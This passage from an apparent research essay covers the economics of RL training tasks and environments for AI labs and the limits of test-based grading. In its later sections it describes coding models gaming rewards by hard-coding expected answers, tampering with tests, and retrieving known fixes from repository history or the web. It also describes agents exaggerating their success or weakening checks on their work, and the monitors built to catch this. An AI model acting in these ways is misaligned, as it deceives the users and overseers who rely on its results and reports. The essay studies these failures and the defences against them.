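Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Two founders independently said that labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a task. The environment can be a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

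Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI labs. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from mid-2026, Foody said that a legal task is typically priced at $2,000 and that Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000. Most of the cost is labour. An expert who spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500.

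Foody's example shows what the hours are spent on. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the emails, messages and files that would go with it. AI models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. One task asked for the maximum liability of an oil tanker company under a particular law. The lawyers also had to write the criteria for marking the answer, and Mercor checked that the scores on sample attempts made sense.

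According to Foody, a model can't do this last part itself, except in mathematics and some coding tasks. It might get half the criteria right and half wrong, which makes the score too noisy for training. Foody's business depends on labs believing this, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described quality as the hard part. They found experts easily enough, but had more trouble managing them and making sure that contractors didn't hand the work to a language model.

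These prices are an imperfect measure of how hard a task is to check. Foody said that Mercor also bases them on what a better model is worth to the customer, so a legal task may cost $2,000 partly because labs badly want legal skills. Anyone who used market prices to separate the effect of checks from the effect of demand would count some of the demand as a cost of checking.

### Spreading the cost of a copied website

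A copied website looks very expensive next to a code repository, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks. A copy of a travel site, for example, can serve for finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in one city and then for many other searches. A code environment more often supports a single task. *daVinci-Env* gives a cost for building code environments automatically: *daVinci-Env* (2026) puts it at $19.66 each. If each copied product supports 300 tasks, the comparison looks like this:

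| Environment | Cost | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | $19.66 | 1 | about $20 |
| Website copy | $20,000 | 300 | about $67 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product | $300,000 | 300 | $1,000 |

An ordinary website therefore costs only about three times as much per task as a repository, and less if the lab reuses it for later models, as Kourabi and Patel say labs do. The larger difference is that a repository already contains a description of the problem and a test, while somebody has to write the 300 website tasks and their graders. At $200 each, the bottom of the usual range, this brings the total cost of a website task to $267.

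A faithful copy of Slack costs $300,000, before the price of any tasks. A lab can spread that cost only if it wants hundreds of tasks in the same product. This favours software that millions of people use over a specialist program in a small industry, even if the specialist program would be just as easy to grade.

### The computing bill

A lab also pays for the model's attempts. Mechanize's founders explained their estimate of $2,400 per task in August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from transcripts of about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the tasks labs were then using. Transcripts had been growing fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 within a year. They took the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model and assumed 64 attempts per task:

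$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

Labs use a task more than once, in experiments as well as in the final training run. With five uses, the computing costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on the task itself, because a poor task wastes that computing. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive, carefully made tasks, so it would benefit from this spending.

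*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a forum post on AI progress, gives a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues assume a similar number of attempts (64 on each of five uses of a task, or 320) but put the price of each at $7.50. In the comments, the writer explained the lower figure by saying that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that customers may pay three times what the computing costs the lab. The writer conceded that much of the gap disappears on the hardest software tasks.

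Later figures for actual agents fall between the two. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports the cost of running several agents on 300 web tasks at the prices customers pay. The cheapest, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, cost $166, and the most expensive, a simple agent with Claude Opus 4.7, cost about $800.

| Source of the estimate | One attempt | 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* | $0.10 to $1 | $32 to $320 |
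| *WebArena-Pro* | $0.55 to $2.67 | $177 to $853 |
| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | $2,400 |

The web tasks may be shorter than the software tasks Mechanize had in mind. Token prices have also fallen since Grok 4. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which a million tokens cost over $2 in June 2026 and $0.99 in early September. At $0.99, Mechanize's formula gives about $32 for one use and $158 for five. These figures are closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the strongest models cost more than the average.

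The objection about mark-ups is weaker for a lab that is short of computing power. Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a lab that trains on a processor gives up the money it could have earned by using it to serve customers. Anthropic reported such a shortage in its share-sale filing, saying that customers consistently wanted more computing power than it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

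According to Foody, Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing for one complete training run of GLM 4.7, a freely available Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks, or about $278 per task. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. If this is typical of professional work, labs have more to gain from cheaper graders than from cheaper attempts.

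### Spending by late 2026

The largest figure in circulation comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That growth could bring Anthropic's spending to a few hundred million dollars, still well short of the amount it had discussed.

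Mercor's accounts give a firmer idea of the market. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In November it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

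These totals provide a check on Foody's prices. He said some labs buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that would cost one lab $100 million a month, while Mercor's entire revenue in June was about $167 million. So most tasks that labs buy in bulk are probably much cheaper than the legal ones.

Chinese labs also buy from American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. The estimate covers all kinds of data work, with no separate figure for environments.

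Labs still spend far more on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and its own staff in the first half of 2026. Mercor's revenue from all AI developers in those six months was about $560 million, less than a tenth as much. Anthropic's total computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

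Erdil and colleagues had expected spending per task to rise in step with computing. The forum post predicted that labs would spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for this kind of training, because they can order more processors more easily than they can recruit and supervise thousands of experts. The totals look more like the second forecast, but they are inconclusive because Mercor is only one supplier and Anthropic's figure includes next-word prediction and experiments unrelated to purchased tasks.

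### Why code stays cheap

Public repositories already contain the fixes and tests that a training task needs, and agents now do most of the remaining work, such as installing each project and running its tests. *daVinci-Env* reports building 45,320 environments for about $891,000, nearly all of it spent on processors. Running a model on the tasks to sort them by difficulty cost another $576,000. The total came to about $32 per task, which a lawyer would earn in 13 minutes at Mercor's example rate.

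Repairs that come with a good description and a test are limited in number, so builders have looked for ways to do without them. SWE-smith, a public collection of 88,130 tasks, takes working code, breaks it on purpose and keeps the breakages that an existing test detects. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, went further and made tasks from programs without using any bug reports, tests or documentation. Most of the team worked at the Chinese company Xiaomi. Their method has four stages:

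1. An agent picks a feature that already works, such as a command that users can run, deletes the code behind it and writes a description of what the feature should do.
2. An agent runs the original program on many inputs and records the results, which become the expected answers in the tests. It then removes any requirement that the description doesn't justify, such as the exact wording of an error message.
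3. The tests run in six fresh containers. They have to fail in both copies with the feature deleted and pass in all four copies of the original.
4. Agents attempt each task. Some look for leftover files that would let them cheat, and a reviewing agent checks whether the tests judged honest attempts correctly. The task survives only if a strong model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The missing code had a median length of 142 lines. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on the tasks, with 32 attempts at each, and it improved on all five outside benchmarks. On a set of software repairs that is also called DeepSWE, the share it solved rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, the share rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program,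 the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

The filtering mattered more than the number of tasks. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks, it scored only 17.1% on the repair benchmark, compared with 17.6% when trained on a random 1,000 of the filtered tasks. This fits Erdil and colleagues' prediction that quality would matter more than quantity. They also predicted that quality would come from full-time specialists rather than automation, but here agents did the checking.

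*CodeMidas* also shows why software is unusual. Anyone can run a finished program on new inputs and record the outputs as the correct answers, but there is no similar way to use a signed contract to find out what a different contract should contain.

The supply of software tasks is now very large. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a collection, released by the company in July 2026, of more than 365,000 tasks from 23 public sets. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 28,600 involve work in a terminal, and 137,600 require the agent to search for an answer. The count overstates the usable supply, because many public tasks have broken environments or faulty tests. Filtering reduced one set from 32,079 tasks to 6,275, which is still more than the 4,500 used to train the DeepSWE agent of 2025.

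Office work has nothing similar. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* mentions 2,500 verified enterprise tasks that the company built with NVIDIA, about one for every 79 software tasks in its public collection. Labs don't publish the tasks they buy, so the real ratio is probably less extreme. They also pay for code when the public supply doesn't suit them. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies have bought failed start-ups just to turn the start-ups' private repositories into training tasks.

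### Coding agents that build environments for other work

A simulated website or office program is itself software, so a good coding agent can write one. *ScaleWoB* (2026) uses coding agents to write both the simulated app and the program that scores the result. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports an average cost of $1.93 per generated website, about a ten-thousandth of the usual price for a copy built by hand. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced environments for 1,118 app tasks at a total cost of $302. In *MintAct* (2026), coding agents made 3,348 variants of simulated desktops and phones, with around 16,300 tasks. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 environments for everyday situations, in which an agent acts through software tools (35 on average) instead of a screen.

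A $20,000 website imitates a real site closely enough that skills learned on it should work on the original, while a two-dollar one can be an invented shop with an invented layout. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to throw together a buggy website "which isn’t useful". About 17% of the *GUI-GENESIS* environments failed the system's own verification, but the project kept them so that it could compare its results with training on the real apps. A model graded the tasks in *MintAct*, so they are cheap to score but do not have a fully automatic check in the strict sense.

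Even with these faults, generated environments complicate the claim that labs trained skills in the order in which checks became available. Labs could make checks for office software cheaply because they had already trained agents to write code. Training coding early, for whatever reason, would therefore have made other skills affordable to train sooner. The growth in enterprise workflows after code is what we would expect if the availability of checks set the order, but it could also have resulted from starting with code.

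### Choosing what to train next

A lab that wants the most from its budget should compare the benefit of one more task with its cost. In simplified form:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{value of the skill} \times \text{expected learning}}{\text{cost of the check} + \text{cost of computing}}$$

Value is what an improvement is worth to the lab, whether in sales, prestige or faster research. Expected learning is how much the model is likely to improve from one more task. It is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds, and low if the grader often gets the result wrong. Foody's rule of thumb is that a good task is one the model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

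The values in the table below are invented. The costs are rounded from the examples above, except for a nominal $1 for checking a board game. Computing costs $300 per task in every row, which is close to Mercor's figure.

| Next task | Value | Learning | Cost of check | Priority per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 1 | 1 | $1 | 3.3 |
| Software repair | 10 | 1 | $30 | 30.3 |
| Legal work | 10 | 1 | $2,000 | 4.3 |
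| Software repair, after much training | 10 | 1/8 | $30 | 3.8 |

If labs considered only the cost of checks, they would train board games first, then software, then law. When they also consider demand, board games drop to last, because $300 of computing is too much to spend on a skill that hardly anyone pays for. Software still comes before law, which would move ahead only if a legal task were worth seven times as much as a software task.

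The factor of seven depends heavily on the price of computing. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task, a software task costs $2,430 and a law task $4,400, so law comes first if it is worth a little under twice as much as software. If computing cost $32, law would have to be worth about 33 times as much. When attempts are expensive, the check is a smaller share of the total cost, so demand has more influence on the order. If attempts have become cheaper since 2025, as token prices suggest, the cost of checks should now affect the order more than it did, unless longer tasks have used up the savings.

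The bottom row of the table shows how law can overtake software without any change in demand. Its figure of one eighth comes from the *CodeMidas* results, where the first 1,000 tasks raised the model's score on the repair benchmark by 7.6 percentage points and the other 4,545 added 4.1 points, or about 0.9 per thousand. Every run had the same training settings, so the model practised each task in the smaller set more often, and the exact ratio wouldn't hold elsewhere. But when a lab already has a huge stock of software tasks, another one improves the model less, and at some point even a $2,000 legal task becomes the better purchase. This would explain why labs moved into office work while programmers were still their best customers.

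The cost of checks alone could also have put payroll well behind code. Payroll has no archive of solved cases, so every task needs paid labour. If a payroll task costs $1,000 to write and is worth as much as a software task, its priority is only about a quarter that of fresh software repair. Researchers' lack of interest may have delayed payroll further.

The rule does not easily account for the full cost of some checks. Foody said in 2026 that labs mostly did not train agents on tasks longer than ten hours, and that builders would have to start making tasks that take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Work of that length usually involves other people. Most people Foody asks say that 60% or 70% of their job involves others, but he estimates that around 1% of AI evaluations measure this. A lab can pay for simulated colleagues and customers, but it then needs evidence that they behave like real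 ones.

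## What passing tests fails to measure

Tests that are easy to run are useful only if they give the right score, and even in software they often don't. Suppose a programmer needs a function that returns the number of days in a given month, and a grader checks it with three tests, which expect 31 for January 2023, 28 for February 2023, and 30 for April 2023. A function that ignores leap years passes, although it gets February 2024 wrong. If the grader adds a test that expects the exact error message "month out of range" for month 13, a correct function that words the error differently fails. A function with a separate line for every month since 1900 can pass all the tests, even though it would be hard to maintain.

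Real training tasks and benchmarks have all of these faults, and researchers measured several of them in 2026.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Builders of training tasks normally confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repair, as SWE-bench did. This validation doesn't include a bad repair, so it doesn't show how the tests would score one. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested bad repairs on 17,861 tasks from three public collections, all of which had passed the usual validation. The team, led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, gave an agent the developers' repair, the tests and a command line for each task. The agent wrote plausible but wrong repairs and scored them with the same grader that training would use.

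| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong repair | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests are too strict or check something else | 4,028 | 22.6% |
| The developers' repair doesn't fix the reported problem | 926 | 5.2% |
| Usable once the bug report mentions everything the tests require | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Usable as it stands | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |

Snowflake gives an example from Amaranth, a Python project. Python 3.11 renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the issue asked Amaranth to do the same. The tests check only that a program can import something called `EnumType`. The line `EnumType = EnumMeta` passes all 20 tests, although it only gives the old class a second name instead of renaming it.

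The 30% figure is the share of tasks for which the agent found at least one wrong repair that passes the tests, not the share of passing solutions that are wrong. A model in training may seldom write that repair, so Liu and colleagues measured the effect on training directly. They had an agent strengthen the loose tests, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

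Training with the stronger tests produced a better model at every checkpoint. That model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the model trained on the original tests solved at most 55.5% after 350. Choosing between them by training scores alone would have favored the worse model. By update 250, the model trained on the original tests had solved 40.9% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the other model.

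Liu and colleagues also compared training on the 7,500 usable tasks with training on 7,500 that had failed the audit. Models trained on the usable tasks scored 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points higher at five checkpoints. Most of these comparisons involve a single training run each, so the exact margins are uncertain.

A model can still learn a great deal from loose tests. More than half of the ready-made software tests in the audit had something wrong with them, but training on one collection's original tasks, before any audit, raised the same small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. The version trained on audited tasks from all three collections scored 65.0%, and the two versions tied at 38.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

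### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tests, but it stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, partly because many unfair tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that were up to the solver, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

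One task concerned Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name crashes before the first check. In a SymPy task, the developers had fixed three problems with one function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

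The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks OpenAI had picked out. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so there was little left to measure.

Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from Django's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or the task description from memory for at least some tasks. When a test accepts only the original developers' choices, a model that has memorized those choices has an advantage over one that works out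 a different correct solution.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and a review by agents under human supervision identified 200. An independent audit in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading models must have passed some broken tasks. Part of the excess probably comes from tasks with loose tests, which OpenAI also counted as broken.

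During training, an unfair test mostly wastes compute on tasks that every attempt fails. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that badly made tasks were much more common among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. A lab that treats a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty will therefore keep some of its worst tasks. A lucky guess does more harm. If one attempt in eight happens to choose the function name the test requires, group scoring gives that attempt a very large advantage, and training reinforces the guess along with everything else in the attempt.

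### Working code that maintainers would not merge

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was an early attempt to compare test results with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two mature open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that passed, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole job.

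Four patches are too few to generalize from, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Adjusting for that baseline, METR found that maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

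Poor style was only one reason. Some patches broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem, so the gap comes partly from loose tests and partly from qualities that tests don't measure. METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. Most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so labs had evidently found some way to train for it.

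Stronger models still have trouble meeting this standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, the maker of Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects created 150 tasks and specified what would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any of these problems gets zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, including less important ones such as readability. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

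In one task, the agent had to replace every warning message in a C++ program with a call to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For messages that ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each of these messages will go there. No test of the program's current behaviour could detect this, because the problem appears only after that change.

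FrontierCode's results depend on the maintainers' taste, and Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check whether the requirements are fair. The 13.4% is low partly because Cognition picked the hardest third of the tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs that consult published solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and the current leaderboard uses version 2.0.

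Small faults of this kind accumulate when an agent keeps extending its own code. Orlanski, one of the developers of SlopCodeBench, reported results for early-2026 models on 20 problems with a total of 93 stages. In the longest problem, agents took eight stages to build a program that analyses digital circuits. Claude Opus 4.6's final program passed 553 of 557 tests, but it had a 1,122-line main function and four copies of the same sorting procedure, one of which was general enough to replace the other three. GPT-5.3 Codex's program passed 554 tests and had a 954-line function for interpreting commands.

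Bad design can eventually cause failures that tests detect. In another SlopCodeBench problem, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected one kind of input at the third stage and fell seven tests behind GPT-5.3 Codex. It was still seven behind two stages later, because it had built the new features on top of the mistake. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) applies this idea more widely. It gives an agent a sequence of changes to one codebase, and most of its graders test earlier features again at each step. For steps where the agent has to make the code faster, the reward is

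$$r_k = c \cdot v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the results are correct, including those of functions from earlier steps, and $v$ is 1 if the speedup beats that of a reference solution. Either failure brings the reward to zero. This is a better measure of maintainability than a single repair, but a messy program is penalized only once the mess makes a later step fail. An agent that can cope with 1,122-line functions might never pay for writing them, while the people who have to read its code would.

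### Reward hacking

Suppose the model writing the calendar function can see the three tests, or can guess them. It could submit this:

```python
def days_in_month(month, year):
    answers = {(1, 2023): 31, (2, 2023): 28, (4, 2023): 30}
    return answers[(month, year)]
```

The function passes every test and crashes on any other date, which is reward hacking. The version that ignored leap years also scored too high, but it was an attempt to calculate the answer and would work for most months.

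A grader that only runs the tests gives the same reward to a correct solution and a table of the expected answers. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, one is the table, and the other five fail because of small errors. Under GRPO, each of the three passes gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. Training makes the table more likely by the same amount as a correct solution, and makes a nearly correct calculation less likely. If copying the expected answers works more reliably than calculating them, the model will gradually switch to copying.

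Hiding the tests and adding one for February 2024 would stop this trick, but agents with a command line can also edit the test files, search the repository's history for the developers' later fix, or find that fix on the web. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that were deliberately easy to cheat on and compared ways to catch the cheating. A judging model was very good at recognizing clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little.

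*The Verification Horizon* measured how often the model's attempts passed during training when it used shortcuts. About 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 72% of those in which the model retrieved an existing solution (4.3% of attempts) and 47% of those in which it tampered with the tests. The pass rate for tampering may be lower because the team had already secured the environment or because the model tampered mainly when it was stuck.

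NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers are starting to encounter reward hacking as they use more reinforcement learning for software. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain described an audit by Cursor in June 2026. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed the repositories' history, blocked most internet access, and ran the benchmark again.

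| Model | Usual setting | Restricted setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, far less than if it had failed every task whose answer it had looked up, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. Composer lost more, and Cursor said it no longer considers Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score reliable.

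Models can also learn to exploit benchmarks during training, and the behavior can spread within days. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the score of one of the company's training runs on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard, but other benchmarks showed no such improvement, and the cause was an exploit. When Snowflake trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the repositories' history left in place, the share of attempts that searched the history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates.

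EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports very different results. Models of similar size, trained with many kinds of reinforcement learning, learned to hack slowly or not at all unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. The difference may come from how often the models hacked before training, since training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some of the attempts. Snowflake's model already searched the history in one attempt out of 20, and programmers do the same for good reasons.

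How often the models of 2026 hack rewards depends on which exploits the environment allows, so no single figure describes it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports some of the highest rates. METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its standard software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. The problem looks less serious in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found many cases and rated nearly 2% as severe.

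### Whether a fixed check gets worse as models improve

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can keep working as a model gets stronger. A check only approximates what the user wants. Training rewards any solution that passes the check, including those that don't give the user what they want, and a more capable model is better at finding these. Tests that no model could cheat last year may therefore be easy to cheat this year.

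The Qwen team judges checks by three criteria. A check should be scalable, meaning it is practical to run on as many attempts as training requires. It should be faithful, meaning it captures most of what the user wants. It should also be robust, meaning its scores stay accurate when a model tries to exploit it.

| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
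| Judging model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Cursor's results support the argument. When Cursor restricted the environment, Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower on each of the two benchmarks, while its successor, Opus 4.8, scored nine points lower on one and 14 on the other. The wider evidence is mixed. Cursor did not see the drop grow in this way among OpenAI's models, and Rogero cites SpecBench, a benchmark on which more capable models cheated less.

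A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Let $p$ be the chance that a model solves a task properly, and $q$ the chance that it finds an exploit when it can't. The share of its passes that are hacks is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

In an invented example, a weak model with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.01$ gets 1.5% of its passes by hacking. If a stronger model has $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, the share rises to 11%. But if the improvement is mostly in real skill, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the share falls to 1.1%. The formula assumes that models cheat only when they are stuck, which wasn't true of Opus 4.8. Still, it suggests that the problem will be worst on tasks just beyond a model's ability, which are also the tasks labs most want to train on.

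The Qwen team responds by improving the checks along with the model. For software repairs, it added a monitor that records the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the websites it visits. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, and training penalizes attempts that match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks and adds them to the list.

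On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average, and the share it passed properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary test score, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model had become much better at fixing software. However, the monitor used in training also counted the hacks. Any hack it missed would count as a proper solution, so the true figure may be higher than 0.56%.

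The team tried three other kinds of reward for work that tests don't cover well. For web pages, a program clicked through the finished page in a browser and a model judged what happened. When a model judged only the code and screenshots, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with the browser-based reward. For everyday programming, the team used replies that the company's own engineers wrote to a coding assistant, taken from 125,528 sessions. About 20% of the replies expressed dissatisfaction and only 3.5% approval, because satisfied users tend to move on to their next request. For large projects, an agent compared the finished code with the specification. All three rewards reflect what users want more closely than a fixed set of tests does, but they depend more on opinion.

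Stronger models also help repair the checks. OpenAI says faults in benchmarks are easier to find than they were a short time ago, because models can inspect every test and every failed attempt. Cognition had the designers of FrontierCode's tasks try to cheat their own graders, and asked Devin to look for more tricks. In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a participant who appears to be a co-author said each hack shows where the check diverges from the user's intent.

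This reply is convincing for loopholes, since anyone can recognize a copied repair once they see it. It is less convincing for quality, because people first have to decide what they want. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At $150 an hour, the rate in Brendan Foody's example, 40 hours costs $6,000, nearly 190 times the $32 it costs to build and sort an ordinary software task automatically. Training tasks may not need as much care as a benchmark, but the difference is large enough to matter for the order in which labs train skills. Labs can check cheaply whether code works, but they have to pay experts to judge whether it is good, as they do in law.

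### More code than finished software

Agents that pass more tests haven't led to a similar increase in finished software, which suggests that tests don't measure everything programmers need. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

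Faulty or untidy code could explain part of the difference, since somebody has to review and repair it before release. But even if every patch were perfect, people would still have to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and support users. Some of the new code may also be useful without being released, like the single-use apps that Karpathy makes for himself. The weak growth in downloads is harder to explain by slow reviews, because only released software is counted. Low demand may be part of the reason, and tests that check whether a program works don't measure demand.

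## The habits a pass-or-fail reward teaches

A test suite scores only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. Over thousands of tasks, though, actions that tend to come before a pass become the agent's habits.

Training can also weaken habits that users value. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the `kernS` bug, one guesses a fix that happens to pass, five submit wrong patches, and two stop and explain that they couldn't find the cause. GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38. A user would much rather have the explanation than a wrong patch, but both get the same score. A stuck agent therefore loses nothing by guessing, and if a guess has even a 5% chance of passing, it earns more reward on average than an honest report.

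The table below labels a behaviour "measured" if researchers have counted it in agents trained on test results, and "inferred" if the claim is based on the scoring rule.

| Habit | Expected effect of scoring only the outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Strengthened | Measured |
| Exploring before editing | Strengthened | Measured |
| Running one's own checks | Strengthened | Measured, but weak in small models |
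| Recovering from errors | Strengthened | Mostly inferred |
| Asking what the user meant | Untrained | Inferred |
| Reporting failure | Penalized | Inferred |
| Stopping at a restriction | Penalized if the restriction prevents a pass | Inferred; real incidents fit, but may have other causes |
| Leaving an impossible task undone | Penalized if cheating can pass | Inferred; one experiment gives some support |

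### Persistence, exploration and checking

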